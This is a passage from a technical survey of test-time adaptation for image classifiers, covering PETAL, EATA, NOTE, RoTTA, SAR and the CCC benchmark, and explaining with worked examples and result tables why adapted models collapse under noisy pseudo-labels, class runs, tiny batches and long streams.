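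PETAL also penalizes moving away from the source model. Before deployment, it trains the model further on the source data, for five passes on CIFAR and two on ImageNet, and estimates a mean and a variance for every weight from the values the weight takes during this training. The penalty grows with the squared distance from the mean, divided by the variance, so it penalizes changes to a weight more if its value varied little in that training. PETAL therefore requires access to the training data before deployment, while CoTTA needs only the finished model.

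The improvement in accuracy was small. In Brahma and Rai's experiments the error fell from 16.29% with CoTTA to 15.95% with PETAL on CIFAR-10-C, from 32.48% to 31.46% on CIFAR-100-C, and from 63.18% to 62.71% on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-100-C most of the gain came from the penalty, because PETAL with random restoration already reached 31.62%. Their most informative comparison changes only the restoration rule, on CIFAR-10-C:

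| Restoration rule in PETAL | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 16.37% |
| Random, 1% of weights per step | 16.16% |
| Random, 3% of weights per step | 16.51% |
| Lowest Fisher information, 3% of weights per step | 15.95% |

Restoring 3% of the weights at random was slightly worse than restoring none, while restoring the 3% with the lowest Fisher information gave the best result. Choosing the weights well therefore allows more restoration before it does harm. The differences are all below 0.6 percentage points, but they exceed the standard deviations across repeated runs, which were 0.02 to 0.04 points. Restoration also reduced the error less in PETAL than in CoTTA, where it cut the error by 1.2 points, perhaps because PETAL's penalty already keeps the weights near their source values.

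Brahma and Rai also measured the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log of the probability given to the true class. Confident mistakes raise it sharply. On CIFAR-100-C it was 2.49 for the source model, 7.38 for Tent without restarts, 1.28 for CoTTA and 1.22 for PETAL. A model that gave all 100 classes equal probability would score 4.61, so by this measure Tent's predictions were worse than uniform ones.

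PETAL's selection rule has a possible weakness on long streams. Random restoration eventually returns every weight to its source value, but PETAL's rule may never restore a weight that has a large gradient on every batch. A large gradient shows only that the weight affects the loss, which depends on pseudo-labels. When the pseudo-labels are wrong, the weights that PETAL protects may be the ones being fitted to the errors.

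## EATA: skipping unreliable samples and penalizing movement from the source (2022)

Tent and CoTTA train on every image in the stream, including those the model can barely classify. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced EATA, which keeps Tent's entropy loss but leaves many images out of training. EATA also adds a penalty that keeps the trained weights close to their source values. Like Tent, it trains only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers. Niu and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation needed for adaptation and keep the model accurate on ordinary, uncorrupted images.

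### Skipping doubtful predictions

Niu and colleagues first tested which images help adaptation. They sorted ImageNet-C images with moderate Gaussian noise by the entropy of the model's predictions, adapted the model on only part of the sorted list, and measured accuracy on all the images. Low-entropy images helped more, and very uncertain ones could lower accuracy, perhaps because their gradients are unreliable. Uncertain images can still be useful, though. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Tent kept most of its gain on similar noise even without the images that the source model classified correctly.

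EATA computes the entropy H of each prediction and trains on the picture only if H is below a threshold H₀. For ImageNet, H₀ is 0.4 ln 1000, or about 2.76. A prediction spread evenly over n classes has entropy ln n, so one spread over 15 classes passes and one spread over 16 does not. EATA then multiplies the loss of each remaining picture by exp(H₀ − H), which gives more weight to confident predictions:

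| Prediction | Entropy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one class, 0.1 for another | 0.33 | 11.45 |
| 0.3 for one class, 0.05 for each of 14 others | 2.46 | 1.36 |
| 0.05 for each of 20 classes | 3.00 | skipped |

The first picture counts about eight times as much as the second. The weight does not depend on the true class, so the first picture would get a weight of 11.45 even if its prediction were wrong. So EATA still reinforces confident mistakes, and it gives them more weight than Tent does.

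EATA gives every sample it keeps a weight greater than 1, which resembles raising the learning rate. To check whether this explained EATA's gain over Tent, Niu and colleagues ran Tent on Gaussian noise with higher rates. At four times the usual rate, Tent's accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.1% at severity 3 but fell from 28.4% to 27.8% at severity 5. At ten times the usual rate, it fell to 12.9% at severity 5. EATA, at the usual rate, reached 57.4% at severity 3 and 35.0% at severity 5.

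The threshold matters more. Niu and colleagues tried eight values on Gaussian noise and found that 0.4 to 0.5 times ln 1000 worked best. Lower thresholds left too few images to learn from, and higher ones admitted images that produced harmful gradients. On CCC, Press and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7 ln 1000, which admits predictions spread evenly over as many as 125 classes, and EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance.

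### Skipping repetitive predictions

The second filter skips pictures whose predictions resemble recent ones. EATA keeps a running average m of its predictions,

m ← 0.1ȳ + 0.9m

where ȳ is the average prediction for the latest batch. It compares each new prediction with m using the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two give the classes probabilities in the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. On ImageNet, EATA trains on a picture only if this similarity is below 0.05.

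Suppose m is spread evenly over the 1,000 classes. A certain prediction of any class then has a similarity of 1/√1000, or about 0.032, and passes the filter. If one class's share of m is 0.2%, twice its even share, a certain prediction of that class has a similarity of about 0.063, and EATA skips it. Niu and colleagues introduced this filter to save computation, because similar predictions give similar gradients, but it should also slow class collapse, because it stops training on classes that the model has recently predicted unusually often.

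Niu and colleagues added the filters one at a time on Gaussian noise, with 50,000 pictures at each severity:

| Method | Accuracy, severity 3 | Pictures trained on | Accuracy, severity 5 | Pictures trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 54.7% | 50,000 | 28.4% | 50,000 |
| Entropy filter and weight | 57.0% | 37,943 | 34.3% | 26,694 |
| Both filters | 57.4% | 29,051 | 35.0% | 19,121 |

The entropy filter and its weight account for most of the accuracy gain. The second filter mainly reduces the number of images used for training.

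### The Fisher penalty

EATA's full loss for a picture that passes both filters is

L = exp(H₀ − H) · H + β Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

where θᵢ is a trained weight, θ₀ᵢ is its source value and β sets the strength of the penalty. (This β has nothing to do with the normalization shift of the same name.) Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which PETAL also uses to measure how strongly the output depends on a weight. Moving an important weight costs more than moving an unimportant one by the same distance. Niu and colleagues took the idea from elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method for training one network on several tasks in turn.

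To estimate Fᵢ, EATA runs the source model on a set of ordinary, unlabelled pictures and treats each predicted label as the target. It then squares the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for each weight and averages over the Q pictures:

Fᵢ = (1/Q) Σ (∂L_CE/∂θ₀ᵢ)²

Niu and colleagues used 2,000 images to calculate Fᵢ, though 300 were enough for stable results. EATA calculates Fᵢ once, before adaptation, so later mistakes cannot affect it as they can in PETAL.

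The penalty pulls each weight back with a gradient of 2βFᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ), which grows with distance. For example, suppose the entropy loss pushes two weights away from their source values with a constant gradient of 0.01. Each weight settles where the pull equals the push:

| Fisher information | Distance from source, β = 2,000 | Distance from source, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
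| 0.00001 | 0.25 | 5 |

The penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones, just as random restoration does in CoTTA. A high β can therefore stop the model from adapting fully to new conditions, while a low β lets more error accumulate.

ETA is EATA without the penalty. Comparing the two isolates the penalty's effect, since both use the same filters.

### Accuracy, forgetting and cost

The table gives Niu and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, averaged over the 15 corruptions. A backward pass computes the gradient for one image.

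| Method | Accuracy | Backward passes per corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 0 |
| Tent, restarted at each corruption | 42.6% | 50,000 |
| ETA, restarted at each corruption | 48.1% | 26,031 |
| EATA, restarted at each corruption | 47.8% | 25,150 |
| EATA, never restarted | 48.0% | 28,243 |

EATA's accuracy did not drop when it ran through all 15 corruptions without a restart. In the restarted runs, the penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, and Niu and colleagues concluded that it does not limit learning. However, those runs were short, so ETA had little time to drift. On CIFAR-10-C the gains were smaller, with accuracies of 79.8% for Tent, 80.6% for ETA and 80.3% for EATA.

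To measure forgetting, Niu and colleagues adapted the model to corrupted pictures and then tested it on the clean ImageNet validation set. Each method kept adapting during the clean test, so the scores partly reflect how well a model can readjust. Without restarts, Tent's accuracy on both clean and corrupted pictures fell rapidly after the first three corruptions and eventually reached 0%. EATA's clean accuracy stayed close to the source model's throughout. The penalty is a large part of the reason, because in a separate test on Gaussian noise, EATA kept much higher clean accuracy than ETA, which lacks the penalty, with similar accuracy on the corrupted pictures.

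Tent did far worse here than in the CoTTA experiments, where it still beat the source model on ImageNet-C without restarts. Evidently, the same method's results on the same 15 corruptions can differ greatly between set-ups.

EATA needs fewer backward passes than Tent but was only slightly faster, taking 102 seconds on 50,000 images with Gaussian noise, compared with Tent's 113. The software computed gradients for the whole batch even when EATA needed only some of them, so Niu and colleagues had to run the selected images through the network a second time. The penalty added only 9.8 megabytes to the 5,675 megabytes of memory that Tent used.

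A stricter filter saves more time but lowers accuracy. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an extended study of EATA, lowered the threshold to 0.1 ln 1000 on a vision transformer. EATA then took 346 seconds, compared with 518 for Tent, but its accuracy fell to 39.5%, from 50.5% at the usual threshold.

### Drift that the penalty did not stop

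Tan and colleagues also ran EATA on the street scenes used to test CoTTA, with ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow and no resets. The scores are mean intersection over union, in per cent:

| Condition | Source model | EATA, round 1 | EATA, round 4 | EATA, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 67.9 |
| Night | 40.3 | 40.5 | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| Rain | 59.7 | 59.8 | 60.1 | 57.7 |
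| Snow | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.6 | 56.3 |

EATA improved until the fourth round and then declined. Its average over the four conditions fell below the source model's in the ninth round, although it was still improving in the night condition. Its average over all ten rounds was 57.0, slightly above the source model's 56.7, but this figure does not show the late decline. Tent again declined much further, so EATA's changes delayed the damage considerably.

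One likely cause is the entropy loss, which keeps making the model more confident. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in EATA and measure it by expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On ImageNet-C with ResNet-50, EATA's accuracy was about 48.4% with or without restarts, but its calibration error was 8.1% with restarts and 14.3% without them, because the model became more overconfident over the stream of 15 corruptions.

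Growing confidence also weakens the entropy filter. The threshold stays fixed while the entropies fall, so doubtful pictures that EATA would once have skipped can pass. Niu and colleagues' counts of backward passes fit this explanation. At all five severities, EATA trained on more pictures without restarts than with them.

Tan and colleagues' revised method, EATA-C, replaces the main entropy loss with one that makes a randomly thinned copy of the network agree with the full network. On the street scenes, its average score rose from 59.9 in the first round to 62.3 in the tenth. This suggests the choice of loss affects long-run stability, although EATA-C also used a different learning rate and did not filter images in this test.

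Press and colleagues doubt that a weight penalty can prevent collapse by itself, because in their experiments the weights grew sharply only after the collapse.

### How strong should the penalty be?

When Press and colleagues ran the 15 corruptions in sequence, ETA was 2 points more accurate than EATA. They concluded that the penalty slows adaptation, because the model has to satisfy two objectives at once. They then varied β on corruptions that ImageNet-C keeps separate from its main 15 for tuning:

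| β | Accuracy on held-out corruptions |
|---|---|
| 25 | 46.5% |
| 50 | 46.9% |
| 100 | 47.1% |
| 250 | 46.7% |
| 500 | 46.1% |
| 1,000 | 45.6% |
| 1,500 | 44.8% |
| 2,000 | 44.0% |

The best value was 100, a twentieth of the 2,000 that Niu and colleagues used. On the main test streams, however, the better choice depended on the stream:

| Test | β = 100 | β = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 corruptions in sequence | 46.7% | 41.8% |
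| CCC, easy | 47.7% | 48.2% |
| CCC, medium | 36.5% | 35.4% |
| CCC, hard | 3.8% | 8.7% |

On the hard CCC streams, the source model scored 1.5% and recomputing the normalization statistics scored 6.8%. With β at 100, EATA did not collapse below the source model, but its training made it worse than recomputing the statistics alone. With β at 2,000, the training helped. ETA, which has no penalty, collapsed on the medium and hard streams.

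Tuning on the held-out corruptions would therefore have led an operator to choose the setting that did worse on the hardest streams. Press and colleagues kept the setting of 2,000 for their main comparison because it gave the better average on CCC. That choice favoured EATA because it relied on test results an operator would not have.

Press and colleagues also object that the official code estimates Fisher information from clean ImageNet validation images, because strict test-time adaptation allows no access to data from the training distribution. The EATA paper says that the method needs a small set of unlabelled, ordinary images, and Niu and colleagues describe the Fisher values in their code as calculated in advance. An operator who had such images could also calculate the values before deployment, but EATA then needs more than the trained model and the test stream.

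Press and colleagues instead used the first 2,000 images of each stream, which are already corrupted. The source model is less sure of its predictions on corrupted images, which probably makes the squared gradients larger and the penalty stronger at the same β. This could help explain why EATA scored 41.8% on the 15 corruptions in their test at β = 2,000, while Niu and colleagues reported 48.0% without restarts. The order of the corruptions also differed, so the Fisher estimate may not account for the whole gap.

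## Streams that cause fast collapse: runs of one class, tiny batches and mixed conditions (2022–2023)

The image-classification tests of Tent, CoTTA and EATA mostly used shuffled images, with many classes and one kind of corruption in each batch. A deployed camera may film only cars for ten minutes, deliver one image at a time, or send a batch that mixes fog with sensor noise. On such streams, an adapted model can do worse than the source model almost from the start.

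### A batch with only one class in it

Suppose one channel of a network separates cats from dogs. On clear pictures cats give values near +1 and dogs near −1, and the later layers treat a positive value as a cat. Fog adds 3 to everything. The table shows what recomputed batch statistics do to two foggy batches:

| Batch | Activations | Mean | Standard deviation | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
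| Two cats, two dogs | 3.9, 4.1, 1.9, 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, −1.1, −0.9 |
| Four cats | 3.9, 4.1, 3.9, 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |

The mean of the mixed batch captures the effect of the fog, so subtracting it corrects every picture. When the batch contains only cats, the mean also includes the features that identify cats, so subtracting it removes those too. Dividing by the batch's tiny standard deviation then magnifies chance differences, and the model misclassifies half the cats as dogs.

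Gradient updates add a slower problem. In the earlier example, the model trains one weight, which is added to the "cat" logit of every picture. On a batch of two cats and two dogs, all recognized with a probability of 0.8, the entropy gradients cancel and the weight doesn't change. On a batch of four cats, they all push it up. After seven such batches, with steps of size 1, the weight has risen by 1.41, and the model gives a dog it used to recognize a probability of 0.505 of being a cat. All the predictions in those seven batches were correct, and the wrong pseudo-labels appear only afterwards, when dogs arrive.

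In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured the damage on ResNet-18. They drew streams in which classes tend to come in runs, and for ImageNet-C they sorted the images by class. The table gives error rates in per cent at the highest severity.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, class runs | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3 | 42.3 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
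| Recomputed statistics | 21.6 | 73.4 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 75.5 | 71.5 | 97.0 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 70.3 | 80.6 |

Most of this damage occurs without any training. Recomputing the statistics, which was safe throughout a CCC stream, is enough here to push the error far above the source model's. Larger batches reduced the problem for most methods because they are more likely to contain several classes, but they make the operator wait longer for each prediction.

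### NOTE: normalizing each picture by itself

NOTE replaces batch normalization with a layer that normalizes each image separately. For each channel, the layer compares the image's mean over the channel's L positions with the mean stored from training. If the two differ by less than four standard errors, where one standard error is σ/√L and σ is the stored standard deviation, the layer uses the stored mean. Otherwise, it moves the stored mean towards the image's mean by the amount over this limit. With a stored mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and 64 positions, the limit is 0.5. The layer therefore uses 0 for an image with a mean of 0.3, and 2.5 for a foggy image with a mean of 3. It treats the variance in the same way. A run of images from one class cannot distort the calculation, because it doesn't use other images. However, the correction can erase class information carried in a channel's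 mean, and Gong and colleagues warn that too low a limit removes useful features.

NOTE trains on a memory of 64 pictures, stored with their predicted labels. Once the memory is full, a new picture from outside its largest class replaces a random picture from that class. A new picture from the largest class replaces a random one of the same class with probability m/n, where m is the number of pictures of that class in memory and n is the number seen so far. For example, if cats are the largest class, with ten in memory, the 1,000th cat has a 1% chance of being stored. After every 64 incoming pictures, NOTE takes one entropy-minimization step on the memory's contents and adjusts the stored statistics slightly.

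On CIFAR-10-C, the new layer alone cut the error from 42.3% to 24.6% before any adaptation, and adding the memory and updates lowered it to 21.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from a change to the source model, which Gong and colleagues had trained with the new layers in place. Anyone using an ordinary trained network would have to retrain it. Balancing the classes in the memory had little effect. A memory that sampled evenly over time and ignored the predicted labels gave errors of 20.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.2% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 21.1% and 47.0% with balancing.

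Gong and colleagues also tested three streams in their natural order. On driving footage with simulated rain, Tent raised the error from the source model's 12.3% to 39.6%. NOTE lowered it to 10.9%, but that gain is smaller than the spread between runs. On movement data from wearable sensors, NOTE's gain was clearer, with the error falling from 62.6% to 51.0%.

### RoTTA: class runs while the conditions change

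*Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, Xie and Li, 2023) combined runs of one class with a sequence of 15 corruptions, without restarts. In this setting, NOTE's error on CIFAR-100-C rose from 45.7% for the first corruption to 98.2% for the last, close to the 99% of random guessing. NOTE fills its memory by sampling evenly over time, so much of that memory may come from corruptions that have already ended.

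RoTTA, their own method, shares its 64 memory places equally among the predicted classes and prefers recent, confident pictures. It gives every picture the score

1/(1 + e^(−A/N)) + U/log C

where A is the number of pictures that have arrived since, N is the memory's capacity, U is the entropy of the prediction and C is the number of classes. The picture with the highest score among those up for replacement leaves first, and only if the newcomer's score is lower. The age term runs from 0.5 to 1 and the entropy term from 0 to 1, so uncertainty can count for twice as much as age. A picture with a certain prediction never scores above 1, and a new picture with more than half the maximum entropy cannot displace it, however old it is. RoTTA therefore also gives old pictures less weight in the loss: 0.5 for a new one, 0.27 after 64 more have arrived and 0.02 after 256.

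For normalization, RoTTA starts from the source statistics and moves them 5% of the way to the memory's statistics at each update. In the example above, a stored mean near 3 would stay near 3 during a run of cats, provided the memory still held some dogs. RoTTA trains only the normalization scales and shifts, and an averaged teacher makes the predictions and supplies the targets. The table gives average error rates in per cent, including those for versions of RoTTA with one part replaced.

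| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| Recomputed statistics | 75.2 | 52.9 |
| Tent | 86.0 | 92.8 |
| CoTTA | 83.2 | 52.2 |
| NOTE | 31.1 | 73.8 |
| RoTTA | 25.2 | 35.0 |
| RoTTA with batch statistics | 75.4 | 51.3 |
| RoTTA without the memory | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| RoTTA with plain entropy minimization | 78.2 | 95.0 |

These results separate the immediate harm from the harm that builds up. On CIFAR-100-C, recomputing the statistics gave an error that rose from 48.5% on the first corruption to 58.8% on the last, while Tent's error rose from 53.3% to 98.3%. The result most relevant to error accumulation is in the last row of the table, where a model with a balanced memory and robust normalization but Tent's loss still ended up far worse than the source model, so a well-composed batch does not make entropy minimization safe.

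Each run covered the 15 corruptions once, and RoTTA lost its advantage when Hoang and colleagues repeated such a stream 20 times. *BP-TTA* (2026) argues that RoTTA lags behind when conditions change often because it trains only on stored images. The paper proposes a rival method that starts from the incoming batch, drops surplus images of the most common classes and fills the gaps from memory.

### Networks without batch normalization

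In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), Niu, Wu and colleagues, who also developed EATA, pointed to batch normalization as a common cause of collapse under class runs, tiny batches and mixed corruptions. When a batch contains a single image, its mean is a poor estimate for any other image. When a batch mixes corruptions, the same mean is used for all of them. If fog adds 3 to a feature in half of the batch and another corruption subtracts 3 in the other half, the shifts cancel in the batch mean, so recomputing it corrects neither half.

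Group normalization divides the channels of each image into groups and normalizes each group with its own mean and variance, so it does not depend on the rest of the batch. Layer normalization, the usual choice in vision transformers, also works within each image. Niu and colleagues ran Tent on networks with each kind of normalization, using ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

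| Network and normalization | Source model | Tent, pictures in class order | Tent, one picture per batch | Tent, 15 corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50, group | 30.6 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 13.4 |
| Vision transformer, layer | 29.9 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 16.5 |

Accuracy on the batch-normalized network fell to near chance in every case. The group-normalized ResNet and the transformer did better, but the ResNet was always less accurate than its source model. The transformer had good average accuracy but failed on some corruptions. When the stream was ordered by class, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy on defocus blur from 29.1% to 54.4% but lowered it on shot noise from 6.7% to 1.4%.

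On mixed corruptions, the batch-normalized network's accuracy rose from 2.3% with batches of 64 images to 16.4% with batches of 1,024. Larger batches may have helped by providing better normalization statistics. Another possible explanation is that they reduced the number of updates over the 750,000 images from about 11,700 to about 730 at the same learning rate, leaving fewer chances for the model to go wrong.

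### Large gradients and the sharpness-aware update

To find out why networks without batch normalization still fail, Niu and colleagues ran Tent on the group-normalized ResNet, using ordinary batches of shuffled images with Gaussian noise. At severity 5, the model gradually came to predict one class for every image. As this began, the size of the gradient over all trained weights rose sharply, then fell almost to zero. At severity 3, the gradient stayed steady and the model did not collapse.

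Niu and colleagues concluded that a few noisy images with large gradients destabilize the model. The timing alone would also fit the reverse explanation, that the collapse itself produces the large gradients. Experiments that limited the gradient's size supported their conclusion only partly. On the transformer with shot noise, a tight limit prevented collapse but left accuracy barely above the source model's, and with a looser limit the model still collapsed.

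Their method, SAR, approaches the problem in two ways. It skips any picture whose entropy exceeds 0.4 ln 1000, the threshold that EATA uses, because many pictures with large gradients also have high entropy. For those that remain, it looks for weights at which a bad update would do little harm. The objective is the worst entropy E within a small distance ρ of the current weights θ:

minimize over θ the maximum of E(θ + ε), for all ε of length at most ρ

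SAR approximates this with two gradient calculations per update:

1. It computes the gradient g of the entropy at θ and moves uphill to θ + ρg/‖g‖, with ρ = 0.05.
2. It computes the gradient at that point, returns to θ and takes the descent step with the new gradient.

Two valleys might each have entropy ½aw² at distance w from the bottom, with a = 100 in one and a = 1 in the other. Moving 0.05 from the bottom raises the entropy by 0.125 in the first and by 0.00125 in the second. The bottoms are equally low, so plain entropy minimization does not distinguish between them, whereas SAR's objective is lower at the bottom of the flatter one.

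The extra calculation adds little time because the filter removes so many images. On 50,000 images with Gaussian noise, SAR trained on 12,710 and took 115 seconds, compared with 110 for Tent. SAR also leaves the normalization weights in the last layers unchanged, since changes there affect the predictions more.

### Why very low entropy is a warning sign

As a last resort, SAR resets the model, a step called model recovery. It keeps a moving average of the entropy, e ← 0.9e + 0.1E, and returns all the trained weights to their source values when e drops below 0.2. Later methods use other triggers for the reset.

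A prediction of 95% for one class and 5% for another has an entropy of about 0.2. A model whose average entropy is below this threshold is therefore nearly certain about most pictures, although even the best models in these tests are often wrong on badly corrupted images. A model that confidently gives every picture the same label would fall below the threshold, and further training would hardly change it because its entropy gradient is almost zero. The average reacts quickly, falling from 1 to below the threshold after 16 updates if every later entropy is 0. But an accurate model could also have low entropy on easy pictures, and SAR averages only over pictures that pass its filter, which lowers the average from the start.

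Niu and colleagues added SAR's parts one at a time, with the pictures in class order:

| Version | ResNet-50, group | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization | 24.6% | 47.6% |
| With the entropy filter | 31.7% | 53.1% |
| With the sharpness-aware update | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| With recovery | 37.0% | 58.2% |

The rise from 54.5% to 58.2% comes from two of the 15 corruptions. Accuracy rose from 19.7% to 49.1% on snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% on frost, and did not change on the other 13. On the ResNet, accuracy on elastic distortion was 9.2% with or without recovery, about half the source model's 18.7%, which suggests that a model can collapse without its average entropy ever reaching 0.2. Adding recovery to Tent raised the ResNet's average accuracy from 22.0% to 26.1%, still below the source model's 30.6%.

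### Signs of collapse inside the network

The same group later looked at the features, the numbers that the last layer turns into class scores. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, tracked two quantities. "Redundancy" measures how strongly the features correlate with one another. "Inequity" measures how biased the model is towards particular classes. To compute it, they average the features of a batch, classify that average and take

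I = log C − H

where H is the entropy of the resulting prediction. If no class is favoured, the prediction is uniform and I is 0. If one class takes everything, I is log C, or 6.9 for ImageNet. When the ResNet collapsed on Gaussian noise, inequity grew faster and faster early in the run. Redundancy stayed level while adaptation was still improving accuracy, then rose sharply as the model collapsed.

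SAR², an extension of SAR, adds a penalty on each quantity to SAR's loss. Averaging over a batch that contains only one image or one class isn't useful, so SAR² keeps a running average of the features for each predicted class and computes the penalties from those averages. The table shows accuracy (%) on ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Network and test | Source model | SAR | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|
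| ResNet-50 (group), class order | 30.6 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-50 (group), one picture per batch | 30.6 | 34.5 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-50 (group), mixed corruptions | 30.6 | 38.3 | 43.3 |
| ResNet-50 (group), class order, no restart between corruptions | 30.6 | 27.4 | 49.3 |
| Vision transformer, class order | 29.9 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
| Vision transformer, one picture per batch | 29.9 | 56.3 | 67.4 |
| Vision transformer, mixed corruptions | 29.9 | 57.1 | 61.2 |

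SAR² takes about twice as long as SAR and uses a learning rate four to five times as high, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference. The fourth row is closest to long-term use. In that row, SAR did worse than the source model, although it had beaten that model when restarted at each corruption.

Recovery probably did nothing to stop the ResNet's accuracy from falling below the source model's. Niu and colleagues report that SAR triggered recovery only three times in all their experiments, and SAR² never did. The 2023 results show three large jumps in accuracy from recovery, all on the vision transformer: snow and frost in class order, and frost with one image per batch. If those were the three times, recovery never triggered on the ResNet.

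## A stream long enough to show collapse: the CCC benchmark (2023)

When every batch contains a good mix of classes, adaptation usually lowers accuracy slowly, and a test can end before the drop is large. By 2023 the usual long test for ImageNet models ran through the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions one after another at the highest severity. Press and colleagues call this stream Concatenated ImageNet-C (CIN-C). They found it too short and too uneven to show which methods are stable, so they built a stream ten times as long, called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). Six of the seven self-training methods they tested on CCC were less accurate than the source model on at least two of the three difficulty levels.

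### What CIN-C could not show

CIN-C has 50,000 images of each corruption, or 750,000 in total. According to Press and colleagues, the papers that introduced CoTTA, EATA and NOTE all used it to show that Tent collapses and that their own methods do not.

Those tests may have differed in length. Lim and colleagues describe CIN-C's 50,000 images per corruption as ten times the original number, which suggests that some researchers had used a reduced set of 5,000. If Wang and colleagues used the smaller set in 2022, that would help explain why Tent reached 33.5% accuracy in their ImageNet-C test but only 15.6% when Press and colleagues tested it on CIN-C, where the source model scored 18.0%.

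In some cases, even CIN-C's 750,000 images were too few to show whether a method would collapse. CoTTA's accuracy, for example, declined over the stream but was still above the source model's at the end, so it was unclear whether it would level off or keep falling.

The difficulty of CIN-C also jumps from one corruption to the next. Lim and colleagues picked out four ImageNet-C corruptions on which ResNet-50 scores below 10%. It averages 3.1% on those four and 18.0% over all 15, so it must average about 23% on the other 11. When accuracy drops at a change of corruption, the model may have deteriorated or the new images may be harder. The order of the corruptions also affects the result. Tent's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points over ten different orders.

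Finally, CIN-C always switches abruptly from one full-strength corruption to another, whereas real changes can be gradual, as when dust builds up on a lens over weeks.

### Two corruptions on every picture

Press, Schneider and colleagues presented an early version of the CCC benchmark at a 2022 workshop. The benchmark applies two corruptions to each picture, so that one can fade out while the other grows and the picture stays about equally hard to classify.

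ImageNet-C has five severity levels, which are too coarse for smooth changes. Press and colleagues interpolated between them to get 21 levels, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Four values then describe any corrupted picture: the first corruption, its severity, the second corruption and its severity. The order matters because adding snow to a blurred picture gives a different result from blurring a snowy one.

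Press and colleagues next measured how hard each combination is by applying it to 5,000 ImageNet validation images and recording the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50. There are 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs of different corruptions and 21 × 21 = 441 pairs of severities, which makes 92,610 combinations. At 5,000 images each, this gives the 463 million corrupted images they report.

The measurements give a grid of accuracies for each pair of corruptions, and a transition is a path through that grid. The path starts with the first corruption alone. Each step either lowers the first corruption's severity by 0.25 or raises the second's by 0.25, and the path ends when the first corruption's severity reaches zero. The published algorithm chooses the path whose average accuracy is closest to a target, so individual points on the path can be somewhat easier or harder than the target.

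Here is how a medium-difficulty stream might change from zoom blur to snow. The severities and accuracies are invented, but the path has 34 points, which is about average for this difficulty.

| Point on the path | Zoom blur | Snow | Source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 17.3% |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 16.6% |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.25 | 17.4% |
| 17 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 17.1% |
| 33 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 16.5% |
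| 34 | 0 | 4.25 | 17.0% |

Halfway through the transition, the two moderate corruptions together are as hard for the source model as the one severe corruption was at the start. If the stream supplies 2,000 images at each point, the transition takes 68,000 images, or about 1,060 batches. Snow then becomes the first corruption of the next pair and fades while a third one grows. A stream of 7.5 million images can contain about 110 such transitions.

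### Difficulty, speed and order

CCC has three difficulty levels. The source model's accuracy is about 34% on CCC-Easy, 17% on CCC-Medium and 2% on CCC-Hard. Press and colleagues' published code uses nominal targets of 40, 20 and 0, so a stream labelled "baseline 20" is CCC-Medium. Each level comes at three speeds, with 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images at each point on a path, and in three random orders of corruptions. That makes nine streams per level and 27 in all. CCC-Medium at 2,000 images per point roughly matches CIN-C in difficulty and pace.

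Harder streams have longer transitions. The average path has 22.8 points on CCC-Easy and 33.9 on CCC-Medium, while every path on CCC-Hard has exactly 41. A path of 41 points has 40 steps, which is possible only if the first corruption falls from the highest severity, 5, to 0 and the second rises from 0 to 5.

### Results for ResNet-50

Press and colleagues also tested three methods not described above. Robust Pseudo-Labeling (RPL) uses a teacher and a student with a loss that tolerates some wrong labels. Soft Likelihood Ratio (SLR) replaces entropy with a loss that continues to train the model on confident predictions, and adds a term that favours an even spread of predicted classes. Conjugate Pseudo Labels (CPL) uses meta-learning to find a suitable training objective.

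All the methods recomputed the normalization statistics for each batch of 64 images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten orders for CIN-C and over nine streams for each level of CCC.

| Method | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
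| RPL | 21.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| SLR | 12.4 | 22.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| CPL | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
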